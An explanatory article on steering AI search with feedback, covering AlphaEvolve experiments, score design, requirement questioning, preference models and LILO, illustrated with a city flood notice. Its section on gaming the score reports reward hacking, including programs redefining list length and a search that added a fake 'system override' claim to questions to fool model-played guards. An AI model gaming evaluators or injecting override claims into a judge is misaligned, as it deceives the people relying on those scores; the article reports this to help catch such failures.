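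Bäuerle and colleagues use "intentmaking" to mean discovering and refining an aim by working with the system, and "sensemaking" to mean interpreting what it produces. The mathematicians alternated between the two. One participant working on a matrix problem started with short runs, each correcting an earlier one, and ended with runs lasting several days. Participants learned from the short runs about both the mathematics and AlphaEvolve's behavior. Bäuerle and colleagues compare this to laboratory science, where researchers spend part of their time calibrating the apparatus.

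The city could copy most of this in an afternoon. Its problem statement would be a paragraph about the readers and the river, its starting point would be last year's notice, and its evaluation function would be the instructions for the judge. It could test these instructions for a few cents by having the judge score five old notices, including one that everyone remembers as a failure. If the failure scores highest, the instructions probably need revising.

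The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the test run or the critique agent helped. Google DeepMind was also studying its own product, and the participants had no strict computing limits, which made it easy to start over. The participants still produced research. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve on three families of problems and obtained explicit algorithms and new conjectures, but no proofs. The participants' main complaint was that after dozens of nearly identical experiments, they had trouble remembering what they had changed in each, so anyone working this way should write down the reason for every restart.

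### Giving a sparse score a slope

One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is a flat cut through a space of any dimension, like a straight line across a square or a plane through a cube. AlphaEvolve easily found the obvious answer with n cuts, and n − 1 after a hint, but then it stalled. A member of the AlphaEvolve team blamed a sparse score. Every incomplete solution scored equally badly, so the search had no measure of progress.

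The mathematician suggested partial credit, so that a score of 5.1 would mean six cuts that were close to becoming five. The natural measure was the share of edges sliced, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The team member responded by giving partial credit and setting a high penalty for each missed edge.

The exchange closely matches a known problem, slicing the edges of an n-dimensional cube, and a small case shows why the size of the penalty matters. A six-dimensional cube has 192 edges. Six cuts are enough to slice them all, five also suffice, and four can slice 184. Suppose the cost of an attempt is

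cuts + p × missed edges

where p is the penalty and a lower cost is better. The values of p below are only for illustration.

| Attempt | No partial credit | p = 0.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cuts, no edges missed | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 5 cuts, 20 edges missed | rejected | 7.0 | 45 |
| 5 cuts, 2 edges missed | rejected | 5.2 | 9 |
| 4 cuts, 8 edges missed | rejected | 4.8 | 20 |
| 5 cuts, no edges missed | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

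Without partial credit, missing 2 edges scores the same as missing 20. With a penalty of p = 0.1 per missed edge, missing 2 scores better, but the best score goes to four cuts that miss eight edges, which is not a solution. With p = 2, the complete five-cut answer scores best and the near misses are still ranked sensibly. Any penalty above 1 guarantees that a complete solution scores best, because one extra cut can always fix a missed edge and is penalized by only 1.

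*Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (Soiffer, Itty and colleagues, 2026) shows why the warning about the last 1% was justified. The researchers wanted to slice all 5,120 edges of a ten-dimensional cube with eight cuts. Their own search program missed only 6 edges and made no further progress for a long time. They then used CPro1, a system in which a language model writes search programs from scratch, to generate 1,000 programs. One of the best gave more weight in the score to edges that stayed unsliced for many rounds, which pushed the search towards slicing them. Another produced a partial solution in which most of the coefficients had the same value. Neither program solved the problem, but the researchers noticed the pattern in the coefficients, built it into the first program and found eight cuts that slice every edge. This improved a bound that had stood since 1971.

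Partial credit can also mislead a search. In *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), AlphaEvolve tended to get stuck on programs that worked only for small examples, and the researchers avoided this by giving a positive score only to correct constructions. Georgiev and colleagues found the opposite when they looked for seven equal cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring the distances between the cylinders worked better than counting how many touched. It is hard to know in advance whether near misses will lead to a correct solution, so the most efficient approach is to try both kinds of score in short runs.

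Two more of Georgiev and colleagues' scoring designs are worth borrowing. In a problem about sets of whole numbers, the score was the fraction of the available numbers in the set, minus one for every pair that broke the rule. The fraction can't exceed 1, so any positive score meant a valid set. In a tiling puzzle, the penalty for overlapping tiles was infinite, while the penalty for a row with the wrong number of empty squares was only the size of the error. Similarly, false reassurance in a flood notice still triggers the city's veto, but going ten words over the limit should lower the score only slightly.

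### How programs gamed the score

A precise score is also easier to cheat. Reward hacking, which means raising the score without making progress towards the goal, was a frequent failure in the mathematicians' experiments. One program created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. Others can return data of a type the evaluation function does not expect, which happens to score highly. Georgiev and colleagues also found programs exploiting evaluators that checked only an approximation of the required property.

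One AlphaEvolve experiment shows the risk of using language models as part of the evaluator. In a logic puzzle, three guards stood in front of three doors, and a program had to find the best prize, worth $110, by asking yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. After trying simpler wording, AlphaEvolve produced questions that included a claim of a system override and an instruction to tell the truth, and these earned the full $110. A search that uses a model to judge flood notices could likewise find a sentence that raises the model's score without helping residents.

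The mathematicians usually caught cheating by looking at the curve of best scores, the mathematical objects and pictures of them, rather than by reading the code, which could run to more than a thousand lines. Very small, steady gains suggested rounding error or chance. Some users knew roughly what the answer should be and could see that a run would never reach it. They also let good runs continue to see whether simpler solutions appeared, which helped them tell a real idea from a lucky configuration. Another safeguard was a second metric, such as the best score among candidates with no violations.

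The critique agent caught many common tricks before a run began, but new ones kept appearing during the runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Participants usually stopped the run, closed the loophole and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues did not measure how many tricks the agent caught, and they acknowledge that the evidence for such tools is limited.

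Officials have an advantage here because a notice is short enough to read. After each short run, someone should read the top few drafts and look for anything they share that nobody requested. If all of them open with "Your safety is our priority", the judge probably rates that sentence more highly than residents do.

### What expert advice adds

The problem statement can include advice as well as the aim. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert in the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the results significantly.

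Their clearest example is nearly a controlled experiment. AlphaEvolve had to find small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a q × q grid that satisfy a condition about lines. Without a hint, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q of the q² points. The researchers then ran the same experiment but told AlphaEvolve, without giving a method, that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full amount.

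Another problem was to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best arrangement was probably close to having fourfold symmetry, that the axes of symmetry might not meet exactly in the middle of the grid, and that most points probably lay near the edge. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 112 points after a few days. They didn't run it without the advice, so it's hard to say how much the advice helped.

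Georgiev and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve tries to get the most out of the advice while keeping its gist. This suggests that, given bad advice, the search may spend days perfecting a poor idea. The Nikodym hint avoided this risk because it described what was possible and left the method open. An official could give the same kind of hint by saying that a neighbouring town fitted everything residents needed into 120 words. "Start with the water level" is riskier, so it would be wise to run a few drafts without it.

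### Asking structured questions before the run

Learning from test runs works well if the runs take few resources and the user can recognise a good result. Someone who orders a complex website may have neither advantage. The system in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) therefore questions a non-expert before execution and writes a product requirements document that tells a coding agent what to build.

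The system starts from one sentence, such as a request for a Spanish-language news site, and divides the decisions into a tree. The top level always has the same five parts: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed and security, business rules and user experience. The process then repeats four steps:

1. The system goes to the next unfinished leaf of the tree, for instance the site's target audience.
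2. It asks closed questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options. The user can also state a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. It summarises the answers and adds them to a running record of preferences.
4. It revises the rest of the tree in the light of that record. In the news example, it deleted the branch on market analysis.

Two answers keep the user from guessing. "Don't care" means the matter is outside the user's concerns, so the system drops it or approaches it differently. "Don't know" means the question is too technical, so the system explains it or asks something simpler.

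Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases. For each case, a model wrote a detailed requirements document from a real website, and that document served as the user's hidden intention. A simulated user answered the questions. The alignment score is the share of the hidden requirements that the final document met, according to a model judge. The first column of figures is for coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) that asked no questions.

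| Model | No questions | Free conversation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |

The decision tree did best with all three models, which newer ones have since replaced. With two of the models, free conversation did worse than asking no questions, so asking a few badly chosen questions may be worse than asking none. The paper's headline gain of 54% compares the tree with free conversation on Gemini. Compared with asking no questions, the tree's gain is 19% on Gemini and under 4% on Claude.

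Most of the benefit seems to come from revising the tree. When GPT-5 asked the questions, closed questions alone raised the score on the core functions by 4.7 percentage points. Updating the tree after each answer added another 11.7 points, even though a smaller model made the updates.

Zhou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. Alignment, as scored by a model judge, rose from 0.338 without questions to 0.656 with the tree. Human judges saw a gain about a fifth as large, from 0.453 to 0.520. They scored only the sites that ran successfully, which may explain part of the difference. The model judge was also the same model that had built the sites.

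A deeper limit is that the experiment's simulated users had a complete intention from the start, in a document they could consult. The scores therefore measure how well the questions extract an existing aim, and are little evidence of how well they would work for someone who hasn't formed one. Zhou and colleagues hired one real non-expert for 10 cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions, but this person also worked from given requirements.

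One of those conversations shows how a model's preferences can be mistaken for the user's. The system asked about a tool that monitors website speed, and the person replied, "Don't understand." The system then simplified its questions and marked one option in each as recommended. The person chose the recommended option for two of the three questions. Accepting recommendations is a sensible way to get a working tool, but it reveals almost nothing about what the person wants. Zhou and colleagues also warn that accumulated preferences can amplify an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes the questions that follow.

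### Choosing between the two procedures

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) reviews systems in which people and AI create things together, and ties the choice of approach to how settled the user's target is. People with no settled target benefit from seeing candidates. Those with a broad target benefit from breaking it into parts, and those with a settled one mainly need a chance to correct or confirm the system's interpretation.

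Running the search first therefore suits the mathematicians, who could test an idea in minutes and recognise a good construction when they saw it. It also suits most writing. Asking questions first is better if a run is expensive or hard to undo, or if the user can't judge the result but can answer questions about their needs. It is also better when several departments have to agree, because they can settle disagreements about priorities more easily before anyone has a favourite draft.

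The city needs both closed questions and sample drafts. A closed question can settle in a minute a decision that doesn't depend on any draft, such as whether it is worse for a household to leave unnecessarily or to stay when it should have gone. Drafts help with a word like "alarming", because few people could define it in the abstract but most could underline the alarming sentence in a draft. The official could answer five or six closed questions, read about ten varied drafts, write the criteria, and then try them in a short run before starting a long one.

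### Criteria for the flood notice

*Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) found that people who wrote criteria for a model judge often ended up defining their terms, and in some cases added exclusions and examples. A flood notice needs all of these, because "clear" and "alarming" mean different things to different readers. The city might arrive at this:

| Criterion | What the judge looks for | Effect on the score |
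|---|---|---|
| No false safety | The draft never calls a street safe if the city's map puts it in the flood zone, and never suggests that people at risk can ignore the warning | Any failure rejects the draft |
| Contact | The draft gives the correct number of the flood line | Any failure rejects the draft |
| Clear | After one minute, a reader can answer four questions: Is my street at risk? What should I do tonight? By when? What if I have no car? | 0.25 for each question answered |
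| Not alarming | An alarming passage describes death, injury or wrecked property, or uses capitals or exclamation marks for emphasis. Water depths and blunt instructions do not count, so "Leave by 9 p.m." is acceptable | Minus 0.25 for each alarming passage |
| Length | The draft has at most 300 words | Minus 0.01 for each extra word |

The program, the model and the official share the checking as before, except that the length limit is strict only for the finished notice. Earlier drafts just lose points for exceeding it, because a good draft of 310 words is worth developing.

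The scoring rule subtracts points for alarm but adds none for calm. If the city had instead averaged marks for clarity and calm, "Stay calm. All is well." would get 0 for clarity and 1 for calm, an average of 0.5. A notice that answered all four questions but described a drowned car might get 1 for clarity and 0 for calm, which also averages 0.5. Under the rule in the table, the empty notice gets 0 even if the judge overlooks its false reassurance, and the useful one gets 0.75.

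Before the first long run, the city should look for loopholes in these criteria, as the critique agent does for AlphaEvolve. Someone could spend ten minutes writing the worst notice that would still score above 0.75. It might be a bare list of four answers in officials' jargon, which a hurried judge might accept as clear. If that notice scores well, the criterion needs an example of an answer too technical to count.

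The weights are still guesses. Story draft B, which includes a submerged car, scores 0.75. Draft C answers three of the questions in 310 words and contains nothing alarming, so it scores 0.65. Two officials who read them side by side may well prefer C.

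## Converting comparisons and comments into search scores

Even with good criteria, an official will disagree with the scoring rule about some drafts, and the search can act on that disagreement only after someone turns it into a number. In the original position, the model's scores are 0.70 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.60 for C, and the search is about to expand C. The official now reads all three openings and prefers B to both A and C. The search has to weigh those two comparisons against 20 scores from a model, and they may also be relevant to drafts that the official hasn't read.

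### What each form of feedback carries

The official could have responded in other ways. The table shows the most information each could give, since a careless answer gives less. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Form | On the flood notice | Most it can carry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "B is a 7 out of 10" | 3.3 bits on a ten-point scale | Quick to give, but the person has to keep to one scale |
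| Pairwise comparison | "B is better than A" | 1 bit | The person reads two drafts for one answer |
| Ranking | "B, then C, then A" | 2.6 bits for three drafts, 6.9 for five | The person has to keep every draft in mind |
| Free comment | "B, but the drowned car is too much" | No fixed limit | The person has to find the words, and a model has to interpret them |
| Direct edit | The official cuts the car and adds "leave by 9 p.m." | No fixed limit | The person has to know how to repair the draft |

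A comparison gives the least information, but many researchers prefer it to a rating because people don't use rating scales consistently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that scales vary between people, and even for one person from day to day.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on seven tasks, with 100 online workers for each. Some workers gave numbers, while others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the larger. On the five tasks with a known answer, direct comparisons were wrong less often than orderings derived from the numbers. For distances between cities, for example, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and the derived orderings 46%. Workers who compared also finished sooner on all seven tasks, though they had fewer answers to give.

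The task closest to the flood notice, judging advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, gives weaker support. Workers disagreed with one another on 29% of the comparisons and 31% of the orderings derived from ratings. Since these rates are close and a rating can carry more information, ratings may do just as well there. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers of both kinds on items whose true order is known, and using comparisons only if their errors are low enough. The city could do this with old notices whose success or failure everyone remembers.

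Comparisons have two other drawbacks. The winner may still be a bad notice, as *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) points out, because a comparison measures quality only relative to the other draft. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 3 for three drafts to 4,950 for a hundred. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), participants clearly preferred the rankings from their own comparisons, but comparing every pair took them the longest. Showing more drafts at once let one expert in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) make more comparisons at a time, but the expert found it "more cognitively demanding".

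It makes sense to collect ratings first and comparisons later. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to identify roughly which items are good, then comparisons to order the leading ones. Early comparisons are often wasted on two items that will both lose. Ratings are less useful later, when the remaining items are close together and a coarse scale can't separate them. For this reason, *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows, a fine-grained ranking takes more ratings than comparisons even if the ratings contain no errors. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies a realistic setting in which splitting a fixed budget between the two gives more accurate scores than using either alone.

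A comment can also affect the search by changing what the model writes next. In each round of *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a model revises the current best candidate. An evaluator then picks the better version and explains why, and every explanation goes into the next prompt, including those for failed revisions. When the task was to draw pictures in code, five rounds matched or beat direct attempts in every combination of subject and style, even when the direct attempts had started from the judge's full criteria. On prompt-writing tasks, the method scored 60.0 against 52.3 for the best rival on one benchmark, but 85.7 against 94.5 on another. Models or automatic tests did all the judging, so the experiment shows what detailed criticism can do for a search but doesn't test how good people's criticism is.

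People's written comments may contain less information than other kinds of feedback. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) used several kinds of feedback to improve websites, and people's written feedback yielded the fewest critiques and generally the smallest revisions. With one of the models, recordings of people using the sites led to about twice as much new code as written feedback did, 365 lines against 188. The city may learn more by watching a resident look for the flood line's number than by asking that resident for comments.

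A direct edit is the most specific form of feedback. The search can store it as a comparison in which the edited draft beat the original, and show it to the model as an example of what the official wants. But it gives no evidence that the edited draft beats A or C, and an official who cuts the drowned car may only have fixed the most obvious fault.

### From choices to utilities

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every draft a hidden quality, called its utility and written u, and assumes that a draft's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two utilities:

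P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_B − u_A))

When two drafts have equal utility, each wins half the time. A utility gap of 1 gives the better draft a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. A program fits the model by looking for the utilities that make the official's answers most probable.

Two answers are too few for this on their own. B has won every comparison, so a higher utility for B always makes the answers more probable, without limit. Adding the same amount to all three utilities also changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. A prior, meaning an assumption about the utilities before any answers arrive, removes both problems. Suppose each utility has a standard normal prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The program then maximises

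ln P(B beats A) + ln P(B beats C) − ½(u_A² + u_B² + u_C²)

At the maximum, each draft's utility equals the sum of its surprises. If the model gives the winner of a comparison probability p, the win adds 1 − p to the winner's utility and subtracts 1 − p from the loser's. B has two wins, so u_B = 2(1 − p), while A and C have one loss each, so each has a utility of −(1 − p). The gap between B and each of the others is therefore 3(1 − p), which satisfies the formula above only if p is about 0.71. B's utility is then 0.59, and A and C each have a utility of −0.29.

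The builder can now add 0.2 times the utility to the model's score for each branch:

| Branch | Old UCT total | Utility | 0.2 × utility | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, figures first | 0.974 | −0.29 | −0.059 | 0.915 |
| B, story of one street | 0.937 | 0.59 | +0.117 | 1.054 |
| C, questions and answers | 0.987 | −0.29 | −0.059 | 0.928 |

The search expands B next. If B's new drafts keep averaging 0.55 and the official gives no more answers, the two clicks will lead the search to expand B six times in a row before it returns to C.

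The utilities in the table are only the most probable values, and the uncertainty around them is large. The answers reduced the standard deviation of B's utility only from 1 to about 0.86, and there is still a roughly 22% chance that A has the higher utility. A builder who stores only the number 0.59 loses this information, which the search could use to decide when another answer is worth the official's time.

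### Elo, the running version

The Elo ratings in Google's Co-Scientist use the same curve on another scale, but update after each match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the draft's probability of winning, 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the draft's rating minus its opponent's. K scales each rating update.

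All three drafts start at 1200 with K = 32, a common choice. B's expected result against A is 0.5, so when B wins, it rises to 1216 and A falls to 1184. B is then the favourite against C, with an expected result of 0.523, so beating C adds only 15.3 points. B ends on 1231.3, A on 1184.0 and C on 1184.7.

Elo results depend on the order of the matches, so A and C have different ratings even though the official gave the same answer about both. Elo also gives B only a 57% chance against A, compared with 71% from the full fit, because one step of size K moves the ratings only part of the way to the fitted values. Neither problem matters much in a tournament with thousands of matches, where updating two ratings at a time is convenient. With a few dozen answers from one official, a program can refit the whole model almost instantly after each answer, and the order of the answers doesn't affect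 the result.

### Sharing a judgement with similar drafts

The fit above changes only the utilities of A, B and C. If the search has produced a shorter version of B, the official's preference probably applies to it too. A Gaussian process accounts for this by modeling the utilities of similar drafts as correlated.

Researchers usually combine it with the probit model, which starts from a slightly different picture of a choice. The person perceives each draft's utility with a random error from a bell curve with standard deviation λ, and picks whichever seems higher. This gives

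P(B beats A) = Φ((u_B − u_A) / (√2·λ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In practice, the choice between probit and Bradley–Terry matters little. With λ at about 1.2 the two curves almost coincide, and B's chance against A comes out at 0.70 instead of 0.71.

The Gaussian process makes the larger difference. In the common form given in *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018), the correlation between two items is

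e^−(distance² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. The exact distribution of the utilities then has no simple formula, so programs usually replace it with a bell curve centred on the most probable values, a step called the Laplace approximation. The 0.86 above came from the same approximation. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies this update to a person choosing among language models.

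Suppose the shorter version of B has a correlation of 0.8 with B and none with A or C. Its estimated utility is then 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.47, before anyone has read it. A draft that puts A's figures into B's story, with a correlation of 0.5 with each, gets 0.15. That may be too low, since the merged draft could be better than both A and B, but its uncertainty remains high and a single comparison can correct the estimate.

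Answers also link drafts that have nothing in common. Goldberger and Rudi give the example of someone who prefers W to X and Y to Z, and then X to Y. The last answer raises the scores of X and W, because W beat X, and lowers the scores of Y and Z, because Z lost to Y. This person has given evidence that W is better than Z without comparing them.

All of this requires a measure of distance between texts. Counting shared words is not enough, because two notices can have most of their words in common even when one tells people to leave and the other tells them to stay. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose a small set of interpretable features and score each text on them, and the Gaussian process used those scores. A rule then picked a promising combination of features, and the language model wrote a text to match. On ten tasks that involved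 writing instructions for a chatbot, with 30 evaluations each, this gave the best overall results among the comparable methods they tested. For the notice, the features might be the number of instructions, the share of the text about damage, and whether the draft follows one household. An official could read the list and remove a feature that shouldn't matter.

### Parents and ancestors

The worked example assumed that the official was judging whole branches, but the official read only one opening from each. A program could just as well adjust only that draft's score. Because B has five drafts, its average then rises by a fifth of 0.117, and its total becomes 0.960. A's total falls to 0.968 and C's to 0.975, so the search expands C, as it would have done without the official. The program's choice between scoring branches and scoring drafts therefore determines whether the same two answers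 redirect the search, and the official may never hear about that choice.

The right choice depends on the reason for the preference. If the official likes the idea of following one street, every draft in B shares that merit, so the parent and its other descendants should all gain. If the official likes one sentence about the bus shelter, only drafts containing that sentence should gain. The click is the same in both cases, so it helps to ask the official for a few words of explanation. Faults need even more caution, because UCT averages the drafts below a node and one bad child lowers its parent's score. The city needs only one good notice, so a parent with one excellent child and four poor ones has succeeded.

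Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, avoided scores altogether. Every node stores how often each of its options has beaten each other option. At each node the search takes two options, a likely overall winner and its hardest competitor, follows both to an end point and compares the results. To find the hardest competitor, it uses the share of wins plus a bonus for pairs it has seldom compared:

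w_ij / (w_ij + w_ji) + √(α·ln t / (w_ij + w_ji))

Here w_ij counts the wins of option i over option j, t is the number of comparisons so far, and α sets the amount of exploration. A tie counts as half a win for each option. Only the preferred result then passes up to the parent, which compares it with the winner from its other option. If both results passed up, the latest round would outweigh all the earlier ones.

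On a sliding-tile puzzle, this method won about as often as ordinary tree search with numerical scores and was less sensitive to its settings. However, a distance formula supplied the preferences. If a person had to supply them, the number of comparisons would be a serious problem, as *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) makes clear in criticizing the method. Following two options at every level gives 8 end points for a path of four nodes, and so requires up to 7 comparisons per round. The method also ignores transitivity. If B beats A and A beats C, it doesn't use those results to rank B against C.

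A preference model can make the comparisons instead. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues describe a search in which each node is a complete answer and each child is a revision of its parent. A small preference model compares the answers, and a table records 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The search uses these results to give each node two values, one relative to all the other answers and one relative to its neighbours in the tree. This method would suit the flood notice, where the nodes are drafts that a reader can compare directly. It suits partial reasoning less well, since people often can't tell which of two half-finished proofs will work out.

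### How much weight an answer should get

The official's answers don't determine the weight of 0.2. Any weight above about 0.06 would have made B the next branch. At 0.2, the two answers offset a difference of 0.18 in the model's scores, which is more than the gap between A and B.

A reasonable way to choose the weight is to have the official compare 20 or 30 pairs, set some of the answers aside, and see which weight best predicts those. If the model's scores alone predict the official's choices well, the weight can be low. If they predict no better than chance, the weight should be high, and the city should probably reconsider its choice of judge.

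The influence also grows with the evidence, even at a fixed weight. If three officials each gave the same two answers, the gap between B and the others would grow from 0.88 to 1.56. A cap on the total adjustment is therefore sensible, in case the answers are consistent but wrong.

Similar concerns arise in Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing experiments when only a few can be run. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the result of each untried option and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A rule called an acquisition function then picks the next option, balancing high predictions against high uncertainty. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that putting a language model's suggestions directly into the acquisition function can destabilise the search. Its method shifts the predicted values and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. *HapBO*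 (2026) records an expert's belief once, in words, and converts it into a function with values between 0 and 1. It applies this function through a bounded multiplier, which limits how much a mistaken belief can affect the search.

Like these methods, the 0.2 rule changes the score and leaves UCT's exploration bonus alone, which is useful because the search will still visit A and C from time to time. But an official's answer, unlike a model's suggestion, is new evidence about what the city wants, so it should reduce the uncertainty as well as change the score.

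### Noisy and contradictory answers

Suppose the official sees A and B again an hour later and picks A. Fitting all three comparisons gives utilities of 0.26 for B, 0.09 for A and −0.35 for C. B stays slightly ahead because it also beat C, but the estimated chance that the official prefers it to A falls from 71% to 54%. The UCT totals become 0.991 for A, 0.990 for B and 0.917 for C, so the search expands A, which leads by only 0.001. A near tie seems fair, since the official has chosen each of them once. If the official's preferences are instead circular, with B over A, A over C and C over B, all three utilities return to zero and the model's scores determine which candidate the search expands.

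The noisier the official's answers are, the less each one should move the utilities. The builder can measure this noise by repeating some pairs. If the official had a 71% chance of choosing B each time, two answers to the same question would differ about 41% of the time. Most people are probably more consistent than that when two drafts clearly differ. If the official reverses only one repeated pair in ten, the builder should reduce the noise in the model so that each answer moves the utilities further.

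Swapping the order of the drafts helps when repeating a pair. Lee and colleagues had their model judge compare every pair of pictures in both orders and accepted a winner only if the two verdicts agreed. Allowing ties also helps, since a forced choice between equal drafts only adds noise. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that the probit model extends to "no preference" and to degrees of preference, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better".

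Some contradictions reflect real changes or differences in preferences rather than noise. If the official's standards have drifted, the later answer is the right one, and the program should give old answers less weight or drop them. If one official always prefers the story and another always prefers the figures, a single fit puts both drafts near the middle and matches neither official's preferences. The program should then keep separate utilities for each person until they settle the disagreement.

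### LILO: from free text to a Gaussian process

The methods so far need structured answers, but officials would often rather explain their views in their own words. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a language model to translate such explanations into comparisons. It tunes settings that are expensive to test, such as the thickness of the parts in a car body, for a decision maker who cares about several results at once.

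1. Before any experiment, the model asks general questions about the aim, and the decision maker answers in free text.
2. The system tries a first batch of settings, chosen at random, and records the results.
3. The model reads all the results and earlier answers and writes new questions. It may ask about priorities, about a choice between two results, or about how to improve one of them.
4. The decision maker answers in free text.
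5. The model summarises the answers. It then takes pairs of results, 64 per round in the main experiments, and labels each with the one the decision maker would prefer.
6. A program fits a Gaussian process with the probit model to these labels.
7. An acquisition function picks the next batch of settings, favouring those with the largest expected improvement over the best so far. The process returns to step 3 once the results are in.

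A comparison covers one pair of results, but a comment such as "safety matters more than weight" can show which result the person prefers in dozens of pairs. The language model only interprets what the person wrote. The Gaussian process tracks uncertainty, and the acquisition function selects what to try next.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO in 10 environments, each combining a problem with a hidden formula for what the decision maker wanted. The problems were a synthetic test function, two car-safety simulations, the comfort of a room and the design of small neural networks. Each run had eight rounds, and the main benchmark repeated every environment 32 times. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, both ran LILO and played the decision maker. As the decision maker, it received a description of the hidden formula, the true utility of every result and instructions not to reveal the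 formula.

The table gives the best true utility found for three aims on the synthetic problem. In each round, LILO received two written answers, while the other methods received either two error-free comparisons or two true utility values.

| Aim | Round | LILO | Comparisons | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to a target point | 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | 8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
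| Make every measure high at once | 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Reach a threshold on every measure | 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | 8 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Across all 10 environments, one message per round could match or beat 8 to 16 comparisons or true values, most clearly in the early rounds. The advantage then shrank, and when the researchers extended the runs to 16 rounds, the other methods caught up with LILO and in some cases overtook it. A general statement of priorities is most useful when the search has no information yet, while later progress depends on small differences that comparisons capture better. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of feedback. The city would then give comments in the first few rounds and compare the leading drafts afterwards.

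The experiment used only a simulated decision maker, and the results might be worse with a real person. For the first aim in the table, the opening message gave the coordinates of the target point, and for the third it listed every threshold. Few people can state an aim that exactly. The room-comfort conversations are more realistic. In one of them, the decision maker gave the ideal floor temperature as 22 to 24 degrees, then 20 to 22, then 20 to 24, while any temperature from 19 to 26 fully satisfied the hidden formula. Real comments are likely to be at least as inconsistent.

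The comparison between pairs and direct scores is more convincing because only one step differed. When the model estimated the decision maker's satisfaction with each result from 0 to 1 instead of labelling pairs, the search made less progress and was worse at identifying the best result it had already found. Choosing between two options seems easier than scoring one, both for language models and for people.

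On the synthetic problem, the model's labels agreed with the hidden formula 85% of the time in the first round and more than 90% later. The remaining errors may not be independent, because if the model misreads one sentence, it will mislabel every pair that depends on it. If the model turned each of the official's two answers into ten copies, B's chance against A would rise from 71% to 92%, though the official had said nothing new. A program that combines the model's labels with the official's own choices should therefore treat the labels as noisier.

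Some evidence also suggests that models undervalue what people ask for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model revised answers with or without a user's feedback. The revisions made without feedback fixed fewer of the targeted problems, but a model judge preferred them in most settings. LILO's labelling model does read the feedback before choosing, but the city should still have the official check about ten of its labels, including some where the comment conflicts with the model's usual preferences.

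### Using LILO's method on drafts

LILO searches over numerical settings and a few fixed design choices. In the experiment closest to searching over text, it tuned four decoding settings that control how a language model writes news summaries: temperature, the range of words considered, maximum length and a penalty for repetition. Simulated feedback on the summaries guided the choice of settings over five rounds. LILO matched methods that received every possible comparison or every true value, and it improved faster than methods that received less feedback. But it never chose which of two summaries to develop further, and it did not use a search tree.

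Using it on branches of reasoning is therefore an extension that Kobalczyk and colleagues did not test. For the flood notice, the official might write two sentences about the 20 drafts so far, and a model would use them to label 64 of the 190 possible pairs. A Gaussian process over text features like those of Lin and colleagues would turn the labels into utilities, which would enter UCT with a weight, as before.

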